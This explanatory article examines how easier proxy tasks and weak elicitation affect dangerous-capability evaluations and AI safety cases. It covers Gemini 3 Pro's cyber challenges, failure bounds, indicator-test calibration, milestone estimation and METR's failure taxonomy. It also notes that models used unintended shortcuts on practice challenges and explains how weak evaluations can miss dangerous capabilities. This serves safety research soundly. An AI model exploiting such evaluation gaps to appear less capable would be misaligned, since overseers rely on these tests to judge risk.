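# Easier tests and weak elicitation in dangerous-capability evaluation: when they are acceptable and when they invalidate a safety case

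## What a failed capability test can and cannot show

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. The harms are mostly large cyberattacks, biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of human control over AI systems. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run these evaluations around the release of a new model and publish reports on them. When a model fails, its developer often argues that the model is too weak to be dangerous and therefore safe to release.

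A developer can make testing cheaper by giving the model a task that is easier than the dangerous one, or by putting little effort into getting the model's best performance. Whether a failure still supports the conclusion that the model is safe depends on how much a failure would show without the shortcut.

### From a threat model to a release decision

Evaluators cannot test a dangerous capability by letting a model attack a real power grid. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, points out in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that a safe test cannot fully recreate a military system, an advanced laboratory or a real crisis. Evaluators therefore use a proxy task, a task they can test safely that stands in for the dangerous activity.

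Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives a fairly complete example for cyberattacks. The work began with a threat model, an account of who could cause which harm with the model and by what steps. Google's staff took more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous fifteen years and split each into seven phases, from scouting the target to the attacker's final actions. They then asked experts what each phase had cost and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. They were concerned that a model might make such attacks much cheaper.

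Google used the attacks to identify four skills that an attacker needs: reconnaissance, building tools, using tools, and staying hidden. An outside company helped turn these into "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of text. The older of the two sets had 50 challenges, 12 of them hard, and each covered a single bottleneck, such as writing an attack for a known software flaw. The newer set had 13 challenges, each simulating a whole attack with several stages. Google ran the model inside a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools, memory and repeated steps. This scaffold prompted the model to plan and revise its plans, and let it run commands, write Python scripts and search the web. The model got between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, and a single success counted as a solution.

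Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the older set, where the Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6. On two of the 11, it used a shortcut the designers had not intended. Google's experts counted both as solved after reading the transcripts and judging that the model could probably have solved them as intended. In the newer set, it solved none of the 13 challenges from start to finish.

Google compared those scores with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer says it needs stronger safeguards, which Google calls a "Critical Capability Level". For cyber, a model reaches this level if it gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Google also sets a lower alert threshold, which flags that a model may reach the critical level before the next assessment. The score of 11 out of 12 crossed the alert threshold.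 The score of 0 out of 13 was Google's evidence that the model was still below the critical level, and the company judged it acceptable for deployment, keeping its cyber safeguards in place as a precaution.

The critical level here is described in words rather than as a score, so Google's cybersecurity experts had to judge whether the results fell short of it. A score of zero made that judgment easy, but six out of 13 would not have. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website on AI companies' safety practices, had complained about this a few months earlier in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). He wrote that DeepMind's previous cyber results looked low enough to be reassuring, but that the company had not said what result would change its assessment.

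The verdict also covered only one model at one time. Google added a new kind of threshold to its framework in April 2026, according to a later update to Google DeepMind's announcement of the framework (2025). When Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, 2026, it first limited access to trusted cyber defenders because of the model's cyber abilities, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Google published a model card and the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) with the model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) that the safety summary "cannot rule out various thresholds".

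### Elicitation, safety cases and the inability argument

The planning prompts, the command line and the 200 attempts are all forms of elicitation, the work of getting a model's best performance. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, lists the common techniques: prompts that make the model break a task into parts, access to outside tools, generating many answers and picking the best, scaffolds, and having several copies of the model criticise each other. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task, is another technique. The elicitation gap is the difference between the model's measured score and the score it could reach with better elicitation.

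Developers and regulators have borrowed the term "safety case" from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses it to mean a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough to be used in a particular way. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

The simplest such argument is that the model could not cause the harm even if the developer removed every safeguard. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, call this an inability argument, and compare it to saying that a robber will not steal a diamond because the robber is an infant. When the argument rests on dangerous-capability evaluations, they break it into five claims, all of which the developer has to defend:

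1. The proxy tasks are well chosen, so that a model that cannot do them cannot carry out the harmful strategies either.
2. The model cannot do the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning.
3. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
4. The model will stay incapable for the whole period of use, even as it learns or as people modify it.
5. The red team (the people who play the attacker) can compete with real users, and with the AI itself, at finding harmful strategies.

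A failed test directly supports only the claim that the model cannot do the proxy tasks. The developer has to argue for the rest of the safety case separately.

### Why a success counts for more than a failure

A model that breaks into a practice server has shown that it can do so, whatever evaluators later learn about prompts or tools. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes such a success as a lower bound on what the model can do, but a failure as setting no upper bound.

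Even a successful test shows only that the model can do the task the evaluators set. Any conclusion about a real attack is still an inference. Google, for example, treats the knowledge behind its multiple-choice biology questions as necessary but not sufficient for causing harm.

A failure is much harder to interpret than a success. The model may lack the ability, but it may also have had a poor prompt, lacked an obvious tool, given up early, or put the right answer in the wrong format. It scores zero in every case. Shevlane and colleagues warned in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) that models sometimes have capabilities that the research community does not know about. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do is really a claim about a testing configuration if it comes with no account of the elicitation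 behind it.

Barnett and Thiergart's main example is CyberSecEval 2, a set of cybersecurity tests from Meta. In the original results, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflow flaws, a kind of bug in which a program writes more data than the reserved memory can hold. With a better scaffold from Google's Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% of them on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. AI Lab Watch notes that Meta's conclusion that the model lacked dangerous cyber abilities was true. The reasoning was still wrong, because a dangerous model would have scored about as low in Meta's set-up.

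A little probability makes this exact. Let *p* be the chance, before the test, that the model has the ability, and let *m* be the chance that a model with the ability would fail anyway in this set-up. If a model without the ability always fails, then after a failure

P(able | failed) = *pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*).

Suppose *p*, the chance before testing that the model has the ability, is 20%. If elicitation is careful and *m*, the chance that the test misses the ability, is 5%, a failed test lowers the chance that the model has it to about 1%. If elicitation is careless and *m* is 60%, the same result lowers it only to about 13%. Evaluators can't learn *m* from the score, so they have to estimate it from other evidence, such as transcripts or the results of a team that tried harder.

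Researchers disagree about how far that can go. Barnett and Thiergart think the limit is fundamental as long as evaluators judge models by observed behaviour, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached the best possible result. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats the problem as a gap in current science, describing tests as "not yet sufficient" to rule out a given harmful capability. Clymer and colleagues agree that absence is harder to show than presence, but they regard a failure after fine-tuning on human demonstrations as strong evidence of absence, at least for the strategies the demonstrations cover. They also think an inability argument can be strong when the model is far from dangerous, and they give GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, as an example of a system unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

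The two camps are closer than they sound. Barnett and Thiergart concede that when the danger is people misusing the model, evaluators only need to draw out more of its capability than attackers could, even if they don't find its maximum. Evaluators might manage that in principle if they have a version of the model without safety training and can fine-tune it when attackers cannot, although Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations achieve this. The concession does not apply to a model that acts on its own, since it may use its abilities better than any human tester can.

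Developers' own language now reflects the asymmetry. If Google cannot exclude that a model has reached a critical level, it labels the model "cannot rule out" and adds safeguards. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI used the same words about whether its then unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical threshold, which covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. Because of strong preliminary scores, and without waiting for proof that Astra could do this, the company paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

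### The two shortcuts err in opposite directions

An easier task raises the score. If the developer doesn't adjust the danger threshold to match, the likely mistake is to judge a harmless model dangerous. Weak elicitation lowers the score, so the likely mistake is to miss a dangerous model.

The invented scores below illustrate this for two models, with a danger line of 50%. The full evaluation is the developer's hardest and most realistic test for a threshold, run with strong elicitation. Model A scores below the line on the full evaluation and Model B above it.

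| Test | Model A | Model B | Reading against the 50% line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full evaluation | 30% | 60% | Correct for both |
| Easier task, strong elicitation | 70% | 90% | False alarm for A |
| Full task, weak elicitation | 10% | 25% | Danger missed in B |
| Easier task, weak elicitation | 35% | 45% | Danger missed in B |

After a false alarm, the developer spends time and money on a harder test, finds that the model falls short, and carries on. This is roughly what happened with Gemini 3 Pro, which passed the single-skill challenges and then failed the complete attacks. Nobody runs a further test after a missed danger, because the result seems reassuring.

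The bottom row shows what can happen when a developer uses both an easier task and weak elicitation. The two errors do not reliably cancel. Model B falls below the line here, but a slightly easier task would put it above, and slightly worse elicitation would put it further below. Without knowing the size of each effect, nobody can tell whether the combined score is too high or too low.

### Stein-Perlman's claim

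In 2024 Stein-Perlman collected good practices for this kind of testing in *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*. Most of them require more effort from developers, such as fine-tuning the model, removing its safeguards for the test, allowing many attempts, reading the transcripts, and fixing failures that have trivial causes. But he writes that easier tests and weak elicitation are fine if the developer will be doing the full evaluation, and doing it well, by the time the model crosses a danger threshold.

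He gives two reasons, both about models that are still far from dangerous. The first is that full evaluations can be very expensive. Google's test of whether Gemini 3 Pro can manipulate people used 610 participants, and for biology the company drew on a randomized trial that an outside firm ran in a physical laboratory. Spending that much on a model with no realistic chance of reaching the threshold has little value.

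The other reason is that scores near zero carry hardly any information. Suppose a test has 13 hard challenges and allows one attempt at each. A model with a 2% chance of solving any given challenge will score zero about 77% of the time, and a model with a 5% chance will still score zero about half the time. If both score zero, the developer learns almost nothing about which is closer to being dangerous or how fast its models are improving. On an easier version of the same tasks, the two might score 20% and 40%, which would make the difference clear.

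Stein-Perlman has two kinds of easier test in mind. One is a strictly easier task, which any system able to do the harder task could also do. The other is a cheaper indicator test, whose score only predicts the score on the full evaluation, so its alarm level must be low enough that it is sure to go off before the full evaluation's would. He allows weak elicitation only with a sufficiently large safety buffer, which is the gap a developer requires between the measured score and the capability threshold.

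## Using an easier task to rule out a harder one

The argument for testing a model on a strictly easier task is short. If every run that succeeds at the hard task would also have succeeded at the easy one, then

P(easy) ≥ P(hard),

where each P is the model's success rate. Any ceiling that evaluators can put on P(easy) is therefore a ceiling on P(hard) as well. They don't have to build the hard task to get it, let alone run it.

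The most reliable way to make a task easier is to test only one of its steps. A hacker who has to find a flaw and then write a program to exploit it can't succeed at the whole attack more often than at finding the flaw. Testing the later step takes more care, because evaluators have to give the model a flaw that has already been found. The model's success rate at exploiting that flaw is an upper limit on its success rate at the whole attack only if this starting point is at least as good as the one the model would have reached by itself.

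Evaluators can also keep the whole task and add hints, such as the name of the file that contains the flaw. This is usually safe because a model can ignore a hint. It is still worth checking that the hints don't make the task harder, since a hint written for a human may push a model towards a method it is bad at.

A broader version starts from the risk models that require the least sophisticated abilities. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) use these "easiest" risk models to build an inability argument for cyberattacks. In their example, a model helps a technical non-expert find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. If the model can't give even that much help, they argue, it is unlikely to be a serious concern under other risk models.

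This version can only show that the harder harm is "unlikely", because it depends on a judgment about which harms are easiest. People tend to judge that by what a human would find easy, which is not always what a model finds easy. METR, an organisation that tests how well AI models work on their own, rates the tasks in its example evaluation protocol by how long they take a human, and admits that this is not a great measure of how hard they are for a model. Goemans and colleagues also leave new kinds of attack out of the argument, since nobody can list the easiest version of an attack that doesn't exist yet, and rely on monitoring after release to catch them.

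### What a run of failures rules out

A model that fails the easy task every time may still have a success rate above zero. If the rate is *p* and the tries are independent, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the usual 95% upper bound:

*p* ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For more than about 30 tries, 3/*n* is a good approximation. The last column below applies the same ceiling to somebody who gets ten tries.

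| Failures in a row | Ceiling on the success rate per try | Ceiling on the chance of at least one success in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 95% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 26% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Ten failures are compatible with a model that succeeds one time in four. However many failures evaluators record, a model whose success rate is at the bound would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in the same number of further tries. Whether that is acceptable depends on the attacker. The middle column is the relevant one for an attacker who gets caught after one mistake, and the last column for an attacker who can quietly try again on a copy of the target software.

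*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that repeated attempts can push success rates close to 100%, but that measuring this directly is often too expensive, so it predicts success over many attempts from a smaller sample. Such predictions depend on how success rates vary across problems, as *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains. On any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged across a set of problems, it can fall much more slowly, because some problems have tiny success rates per attempt. A short run of failures can't distinguish these problems from impossible ones.

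The bound also covers only the task that evaluators ran. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates a model's success rate on one task from its average rate over a population of tasks. Suppose a model always solves 10% of the tasks of some kind and never solves the rest. If evaluators pick one task at random and run it 30 times, they have a 90% chance of seeing 30 failures. The 9.5% ceiling is then correct for that task, but evaluators should not apply it to other tasks. If they run 30 different tasks once each, the chance of seeing only failures drops to about 4%. A developer making a claim about a kind of task should therefore spread its attempts over many examples.

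METR's protocol includes a rule for when to stop testing. Suppose a safety case depends on 95% confidence that the model is below a threshold. If the confidence interval still includes the threshold after one run of every task, evaluators rerun all the tasks until the interval falls below it. Unless it does, they treat the model as above the threshold. METR adds that evaluators must correct for early stopping, because if they keep checking the results and stop when the results look good, they will sometimes stop on results that are good only by chance.

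### Where the implication breaks

This arithmetic helps only if success at the easy task is necessary for success at the hard one, a condition that *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) states directly. An attacker who can talk an employee into revealing a password doesn't need to find a software flaw, so a model's failure to find flaws gives no upper bound on its ability to carry out that attack. Models do take unexpected routes, as Gemini 3 Pro did in two of Google's practice challenges.

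A developer can respond by listing the routes and testing a necessary step of each, but the ceilings on the model's success rate for each route add up. If a model fails all 30 attempts at the tested step of each of three routes, it could still succeed about a quarter of the time by trying all three, assuming the routes succeed or fail independently. The tests set no ceiling for a route missing from the list. Barnett and Thiergart think developers could justify such a list for human misuse if their evaluators understand the routes as well as the attackers do. They don't see how to justify it for a model acting on its own, which may cause harm in ways that need none of the tested skills.

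A person can also supply the step that the model fails. METR designed its protocol for models that carry out harmful tasks from start to finish without a human as the bottleneck. It warns that the protocol would miss a model whose advice greatly increased the number of people able to engineer a pandemic, or one that was extraordinarily persuasive but bad at using a computer. Either model could fail METR's tasks and still be dangerous. For a misuse threat model, the step being tested therefore has to be one that the human attacker can't do either. For example, if a competent criminal can rent servers, a model's failure to rent them doesn't rule out an attack that the two could carry out together.

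An easier task also can't rule out a harder one when the same fault would make the model fail both. If the model refuses to answer or a tool is broken, its failure on the easier task will look like very strong evidence that it can't do the harder one.

### Why an easier task does not cure weak elicitation

P(easy) ≥ P(hard) compares two tasks under the same elicitation. A developer who tests an easy task with a poor scaffold gets a ceiling on how the model does at the hard task with that poor scaffold. A safety case needs a ceiling on how the model does with the scaffold that an attacker would use. Some invented success rates show the difference:

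| Elicitation | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5% | 1% |
| Strong | 90% | 40% |

The easy task has the higher success rate in each row, as expected. But a careless developer would measure 5% where an attacker could get 40%, so the developer's result is not an upper bound on the attacker's. GPT-4 Turbo's results with the Project Naptime scaffold show that such gaps can be large.

Easy tasks can still help detect weak elicitation. METR sorts its tasks into seven levels, from those that take a person one to four minutes to those that take 64 to 256 hours, and checks that the model's success rate approaches 100% as the tasks get easier. In METR's invented example of results that should be a warning sign, a model completes every task of a few minutes and only 70% of those that take 4 to 15 minutes, but 20% of the month-long ones. METR's scoring method gives this model an overall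 score of 2.8 hours, which METR says to assume is misleading. A model that can sometimes finish a month of skilled work should manage nearly all ten-minute tasks, so its failures on them probably have a fixable cause.

METR's elicitation guidelines (2024) include a related check. A new model should not be noticeably worse than earlier generations at basic skills such as following instructions, using the correct format for its tools, and making a reasonable attempt at the goal. If it is, the evaluators should suspect their set-up before concluding that the model is weak.

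These checks catch faults that affect every task, but they are much worse at catching faults that matter only on long tasks. For example, a token budget, which limits how much text a model may read and write during a task, can be ample for a ten-minute task and far too small for a week-long one. A model can therefore pass every easy check and still be badly under-elicited on the long tasks that matter most.

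### Indicator tests need a wide margin

Failing an indicator test is weaker evidence that a model can't do the harder task than failing a strictly easier task is. A developer might use a cheap set of multiple-choice questions as an indicator for an expensive laboratory trial, but a model could do badly on the questions and well in the laboratory. The developer is relying only on a pattern from earlier models, and some new models won't fit it. METR would like cheaper tests with an approximately known relationship to its full evaluations, so that it could keep the full ones for the highest-stakes situations.

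An invented calibration shows how the margin works. Suppose a developer has run both tests on a range of models and found that

logit(full score) = −4 + 5*x*,

where *x* is the score on the indicator test, as a fraction between 0 and 1. The logit of a score *s* is the logarithm of *s*/(1 − *s*), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100% so that a straight line fits better. Suppose also that the danger line is a full score of 20%. The logit of 20% is about −1.39, so the fitted line reaches it at *x* = (4 − 1.39)/5, or about 52%.

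If the developer sets its alarm at 52%, half the models that score there will be above the danger line. To be safer, it can ask that even a model two standard deviations above the fitted line stay below 20%. The standard deviation here is the residual one, which measures how far models typically fall from the line on the logit scale. The alarm level is then

*x* = (4 − 1.39 − 2*σ*)/5.

| Residual deviation *σ* | Alarm level on the indicator | Predicted full score at that level |
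|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 8% |
| 1.0 | 12% | 3% |
| 1.5 | None is low enough | – |

With a residual deviation of 0.5, the indicator is quite useful. With 1.0, the developer has to run the full evaluation on almost any model that gets more than one question in eight right. Above about 1.3, the alarm level falls below zero, so even a model with no correct answers could be over the danger line and the indicator can't rule anything out.

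If the residuals follow a bell curve, a margin of two standard deviations leaves about a 2% chance of missing a dangerous model that scores at the alarm level. That figure assumes the developer knows *σ*, but it has to estimate *σ* from a handful of models. With 13 models and an estimate of 0.5, the true value could plausibly be as high as 0.85, which would require lowering the alarm level from 32% to about 18%.

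A worse problem arises if no model has yet come near the danger threshold. The developer has then fitted its line only to models with low full scores and must extrapolate to higher scores, where it has no data. This is normal for dangerous capabilities, because the test is meant to give warning before any model has them.

### How well one benchmark predicts another

We have some evidence of how large the scatter between real tests is, but most of it comes from ordinary benchmarks rather than dangerous-capability evaluations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared 15 benchmarks using rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found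 positive correlations for all 28 pairs among eight benchmarks, using models from 2019 to 2025.

So models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, but this gives only limited support for relying on an indicator test. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.68 means that about one pair of models in four is ranked in the opposite order on the two tests. At 0.79, it is still about one in five.

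These figures probably also overstate how closely scores on the benchmarks are related. Epoch AI warns that correlations are higher for benchmarks that cover a wide range of years, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. A developer with a new model wants to know how it compares with recent ones, which is harder to determine. Some pairs also have little data, since Epoch required only five models in common for each pair.

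Another piece of evidence is closer to dangerous capabilities because it concerns long tasks that a model does by itself. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines many benchmarks into a single capability scale. According to chrisg777's notes on the work, the researchers used this scale to predict METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The scale accounted for about 75% of the variation between models in the test data, compared with 62% for a typical single benchmark. Some single benchmarks did better, but they shared at most 13 models with METR's data, and chrisg777 attributes their better results to noise.

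Even a predictor that accounts for 75% of the variation has a typical error half as large as the spread between all the models. At 62%, the error is about six-tenths of the spread. These results favour combining several easier tests into one indicator over relying on the single test that looks best, and suggest that the margin should stay wide.

Predictions about single questions look fairly good when the tests are similar. *Beyond Scores* (2026) used 41 models' answers on one benchmark to predict which questions they would get right on another. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the method rated the first as the more likely success between 77% and 86% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. But the benchmarks were mathematics tests, which are much more similar to each other than a biology quiz is to laboratory work.

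The quality of a fit can also depend on how it is checked. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) tested whether scores on benchmarks of economically useful work reflect a single underlying capability, and whether the score on a left-out benchmark can be predicted from the rest. The two checks gave conflicting results. The prediction check is the relevant one for ruling out danger, because a developer with an indicator score needs to know how wrong its estimate of the full score could be.

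Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that one general dimension dominates benchmark scores, and jokingly names the main remaining dimension after Anthropic's Claude models. If a developer's models share a profile of strengths and weaknesses, they may all fall on the same side of a line fitted to the whole industry, so their errors would not cancel out. Testing several of its own models would then make the developer more confident in the line without making it any more accurate for them.

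A fit that used to predict capabilities well can fail when training methods change. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested ways of predicting the capabilities of models released half a year later, and the errors varied a lot in size between periods. The failures in early 2025 coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The methods used older AI models as judges, which underestimated the reasoning models. Errors were larger for the five new reasoning models than for the three other new models.

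An underestimate is the dangerous error for an indicator test, and the study's judges made one just when models were improving in a new way. The size of their error doesn't carry over to a line relating two benchmark scores, but a line calibrated on old models has the same weakness. If a new training method improves long, difficult work more than quick answers, models will move above the old line, and a residual deviation calculated before the change will be too small. A developer that changes its training method should therefore rerun the full evaluation to recalibrate, even if the indicator score is low.

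### Estimating success rates near zero

Some evaluators have tried to learn more from failures on the hard task itself. If a model succeeds only once in 10,000 tries, repeating the whole task enough times to see a success is impractical. Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two alternatives in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024).

The milestone method splits a task into steps that the model has to complete in order. Evaluators start the model at each step as if it had already done the earlier ones, measure how often it completes that step, and multiply the results:

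P(task) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(last step, given all the others).

Suppose a task has two steps and the model succeeds at each 10% of the time, so it completes the whole task 1% of the time. If evaluators run the whole task 100 times, they have a 37% chance of seeing no successes. If they instead run each step 100 times, they can expect about ten successes at each, and the typical error in their estimate of the whole-task success rate falls from about 1 percentage point to 0.4.

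The method can produce a very small upper bound on a model's success rate even when the model fails every step. In one four-step task, "Implement paper", Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra each failed all ten runs at every step, and Phuong and colleagues reported an upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700. Forty failures on the whole task would have supported a conventional upper bound of about 9% at the same 97.5% confidence level.

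Part of that difference comes from the starting assumption. Phuong and colleagues treated every success rate between 0% and 100% as equally likely at each step. Multiplying four such rates gives an average of 1 in 16 before the model has made any attempts, and multiplying ten gives about 1 in 1,000. Evaluators could therefore get a more reassuring number just by dividing the task into more steps.

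Expert best-of-N is meant for tasks on which the milestone method fails. At every turn, evaluators sample N possible actions from the model and sort them from most to least probable. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first one that seems to make progress. If the expert picks the *i*th action, the method multiplies the estimated chance of success by 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)). A pick from further down the list lowers the estimate more because it means the expert gave more help.

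The method underestimates success on easy turns because it multiplies its estimate by 1/2 even when the model uses the first item on the list. If a task has 20 trivial turns and the model's first choice is right every time, the method estimates the model's chance of success at 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million, when it is really close to 100%.

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested both methods on ten tasks where the real success rate could be measured. Most of the tasks came from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, and involved using a command line, running Python code and solving logic and mathematics problems. The researchers deliberately chose tasks whose steps depend on each other, which should favour the milestone method. They mostly used OpenAI's GPT-4o, with the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo on the easier tasks,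 and ran each task 100 times from start to finish and 100 times per milestone.

They then graded the complete runs in two ways. When success required submitting every intermediate answer correctly and in order, the milestone method did well, and the real success rate fell outside the estimated interval for only one task. When success required only a correct final answer, the real rate fell outside the interval for seven of the ten tasks, and the method consistently underestimated it. The models had found other routes to the answer that skipped the milestones, even though the tasks had been chosen to avoid this problem. Expert best-of-N did worse, with estimates that were only weakly related to the real success rates and consistently too low.

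The test doesn't show how wrong the 1-in-2,700 figure is, because with 100 complete runs per task, Højmark and colleagues could only check success rates down to a few percent. But the bias they found comes from the method's assumptions, so more runs would not remove it. They expect it to get worse on complex tasks, such as debugging a large program, where someone could sensibly start in several different places. Milestones are still worth using for a task that has only one possible order. It is hard to justify using best-of-N numbers as probabilities at all, although the expert's choices may bring out rare behaviour that evaluators would otherwise miss.

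Højmark and colleagues suggested borrowing better methods from the study of rare events. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) has since adapted one of these, weighted ensemble sampling, to language models. The method starts many responses to the same prompt and pauses them at intervals. It groups the unfinished responses by how likely each seems to lead to the rare outcome, then copies responses in promising groups that have few and drops some from groups that have many. Each response carries a weight, so copying doesn't change the total probability. At the end, the method adds up the weights of the responses that reached the rare outcome to estimate its probability.

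Unlike the milestone method, this one doesn't require the model to follow a set path. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average even if they group the responses badly, though bad grouping makes it noisier. Their experiments cover text, such as the chance that a model writes a toxic story, but not long tasks with tools. To use the method on such tasks, evaluators would have to copy the whole state of a computer each time they copied an unfinished run. The estimate would also be accurate only for the set-up they tested, so poor elicitation would be as serious a problem as before. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still in its infancy, and warns that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent once many people use a model.

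Even a sound estimate for single steps doesn't establish how likely a model is to finish the whole task over a long campaign. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the "Implement paper" record of ten failures at each of four steps to find how many attempts, each a single try at one step, a model could make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

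The number of attempts the record covers depends on how much progress the model loses when it fails. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, the record covers 169 attempts, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof, but if it keeps the steps it has completed, the record covers only ten. A hacker who loses access to the network after every mistake is close to the first situation, and one who keeps a foothold is close to the second. The evaluation record is identical in both, so a developer who wants to use it has to argue from the threat model which one applies.

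The authors add that the calculation relies on three assumptions that the test didn't check: the prepared starting points represent what the model would meet in reality, there is no other route, and the attempts don't share a hidden cause of success. The last assumption matters a great deal for elicitation. Suppose there is a 10% chance that attackers find a much better prompt, and that the model succeeds at every step with it and fails at every step without it. Multiplying the 10% chances for four steps gives 1 in 10,000, but the real chance of success is 10%, because the same prompt solves all four steps.

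### When models pass the easy test

All these methods work only if the model fails the easy task, or at least fails it often. Once the model passes nearly every time, the test has saturated. The inequality then limits P(hard) only to about 100% or less, so the developer can no longer use the test to rule anything out.

A model that can do the harder task can also do the easier one, but a model that passes the easier test may still lack the dangerous ability. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, passed Google's easier test and failed the harder one. How much a pass should worry a developer depends on how many harmless models would also pass. Suppose there is a 20% chance before the test that a model has the dangerous ability, and any model that has it will pass. If one harmless model in ten also passes, a pass raises that chance to about 71%. If eight in ten pass, it raises it only to about 24%. As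 harmless models get better at the easier task, a pass can therefore go from a serious warning to almost no evidence of danger.

METR (2026) notes that evaluators sometimes fix a model's budget for a task because a larger one would push scores to the top and make models hard to tell apart. This is a sensible way to keep an old test useful for comparing models, but in a safety case it reintroduces weak elicitation. A model that scores 40% on a tight budget and 100% on a generous one has saturated the test, and the 40% is no evidence that it lacks the ability if an attacker can use the larger budget.

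The developer then needs a harder test, ideally one it has already prepared. METR's protocol says that when a model crosses a threshold of concern, the right response will often be to pause and build better evaluations rather than take expensive precautions against a danger that may not exist. But a company under pressure to release a model could design the new test to get the result it wants, so METR asks for independent experts to examine both the test and its results.

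## How much weak elicitation misses

A score of zero doesn't show why a model failed, so evaluators have to read the failed runs. METR's elicitation guidelines give a procedure for this, which begins by sorting failures into three kinds.

A spurious failure has little to do with ability. A bug fix, a little training data or a small change to the scaffold would remove it, and the same fix would work on nearly any other task. Examples include refusing on ethical grounds and submitting an unchecked answer with most of the token budget left. A real failure has no obvious fix, such as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea or loses track of something it read earlier. A trade-off is a failure that is easy to fix on the task at hand, but the fix might hurt performance on others. For example, if a model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, evaluators could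 tell it to hurry, but it might then make mistakes on other tasks.

Evaluators can't always easily tell whether a model's bad habit is a spurious failure or a real limitation. METR suggests asking whether an attentive person with no knowledge of the subject could spot and correct the mistake, and whether the model consistently errs in the same direction. A model that always underestimates a task's difficulty probably has a fixable habit, while one that errs in both directions probably has poor judgment.

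The procedure needs two sets of tasks, one for development and one for testing. Evaluators first fine-tune the model to follow instructions and use tools, and give it a command line and a way to manage long tasks. They run it on the development tasks, find the most important causes of failure, fix what they can, and repeat. They stop once they have dealt with all the spurious failures and every major type of failure. If new types keep emerging, they need to deal with only the top five types, along with all the spurious failures.

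Then they run the test tasks. If a failure is spurious, they can fix the cause and rerun the task, patch the fault and let the model continue from that point, or count the run as a success. They let real failures stand, since correcting those would mean supplying the ability the test is supposed to measure. They can treat trade-off failures as spurious and fix them on the test tasks, or try to fix them during development and let the remaining ones stand.

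Suppose a model succeeds in 30 of 100 test runs, fails 25 for spurious reasons and fails 45 for real ones. The raw score is 30%. Counting the spurious failures as successes gives 55%, which is probably too high, because some of those 25 runs would have gone on to fail for a real reason. If the evaluators fix the faults, rerun the 25 and see ten successes, the score is 40%. Counting all 25 as successes takes less work and errs on the side of caution.

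This gives evaluators a lot of discretion, so METR wants a third party to be able to check each failed run against its transcript. METR also treats a score that drops after evaluators exclude or repeat runs as evidence of gaming. It wants evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and ideally another team would then try to find one. METR calls all of this "reasoned guesses". When it wrote the guidelines, it had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed by experiment that the three kinds of failure behave as it expects.

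### Faults that hide almost everything

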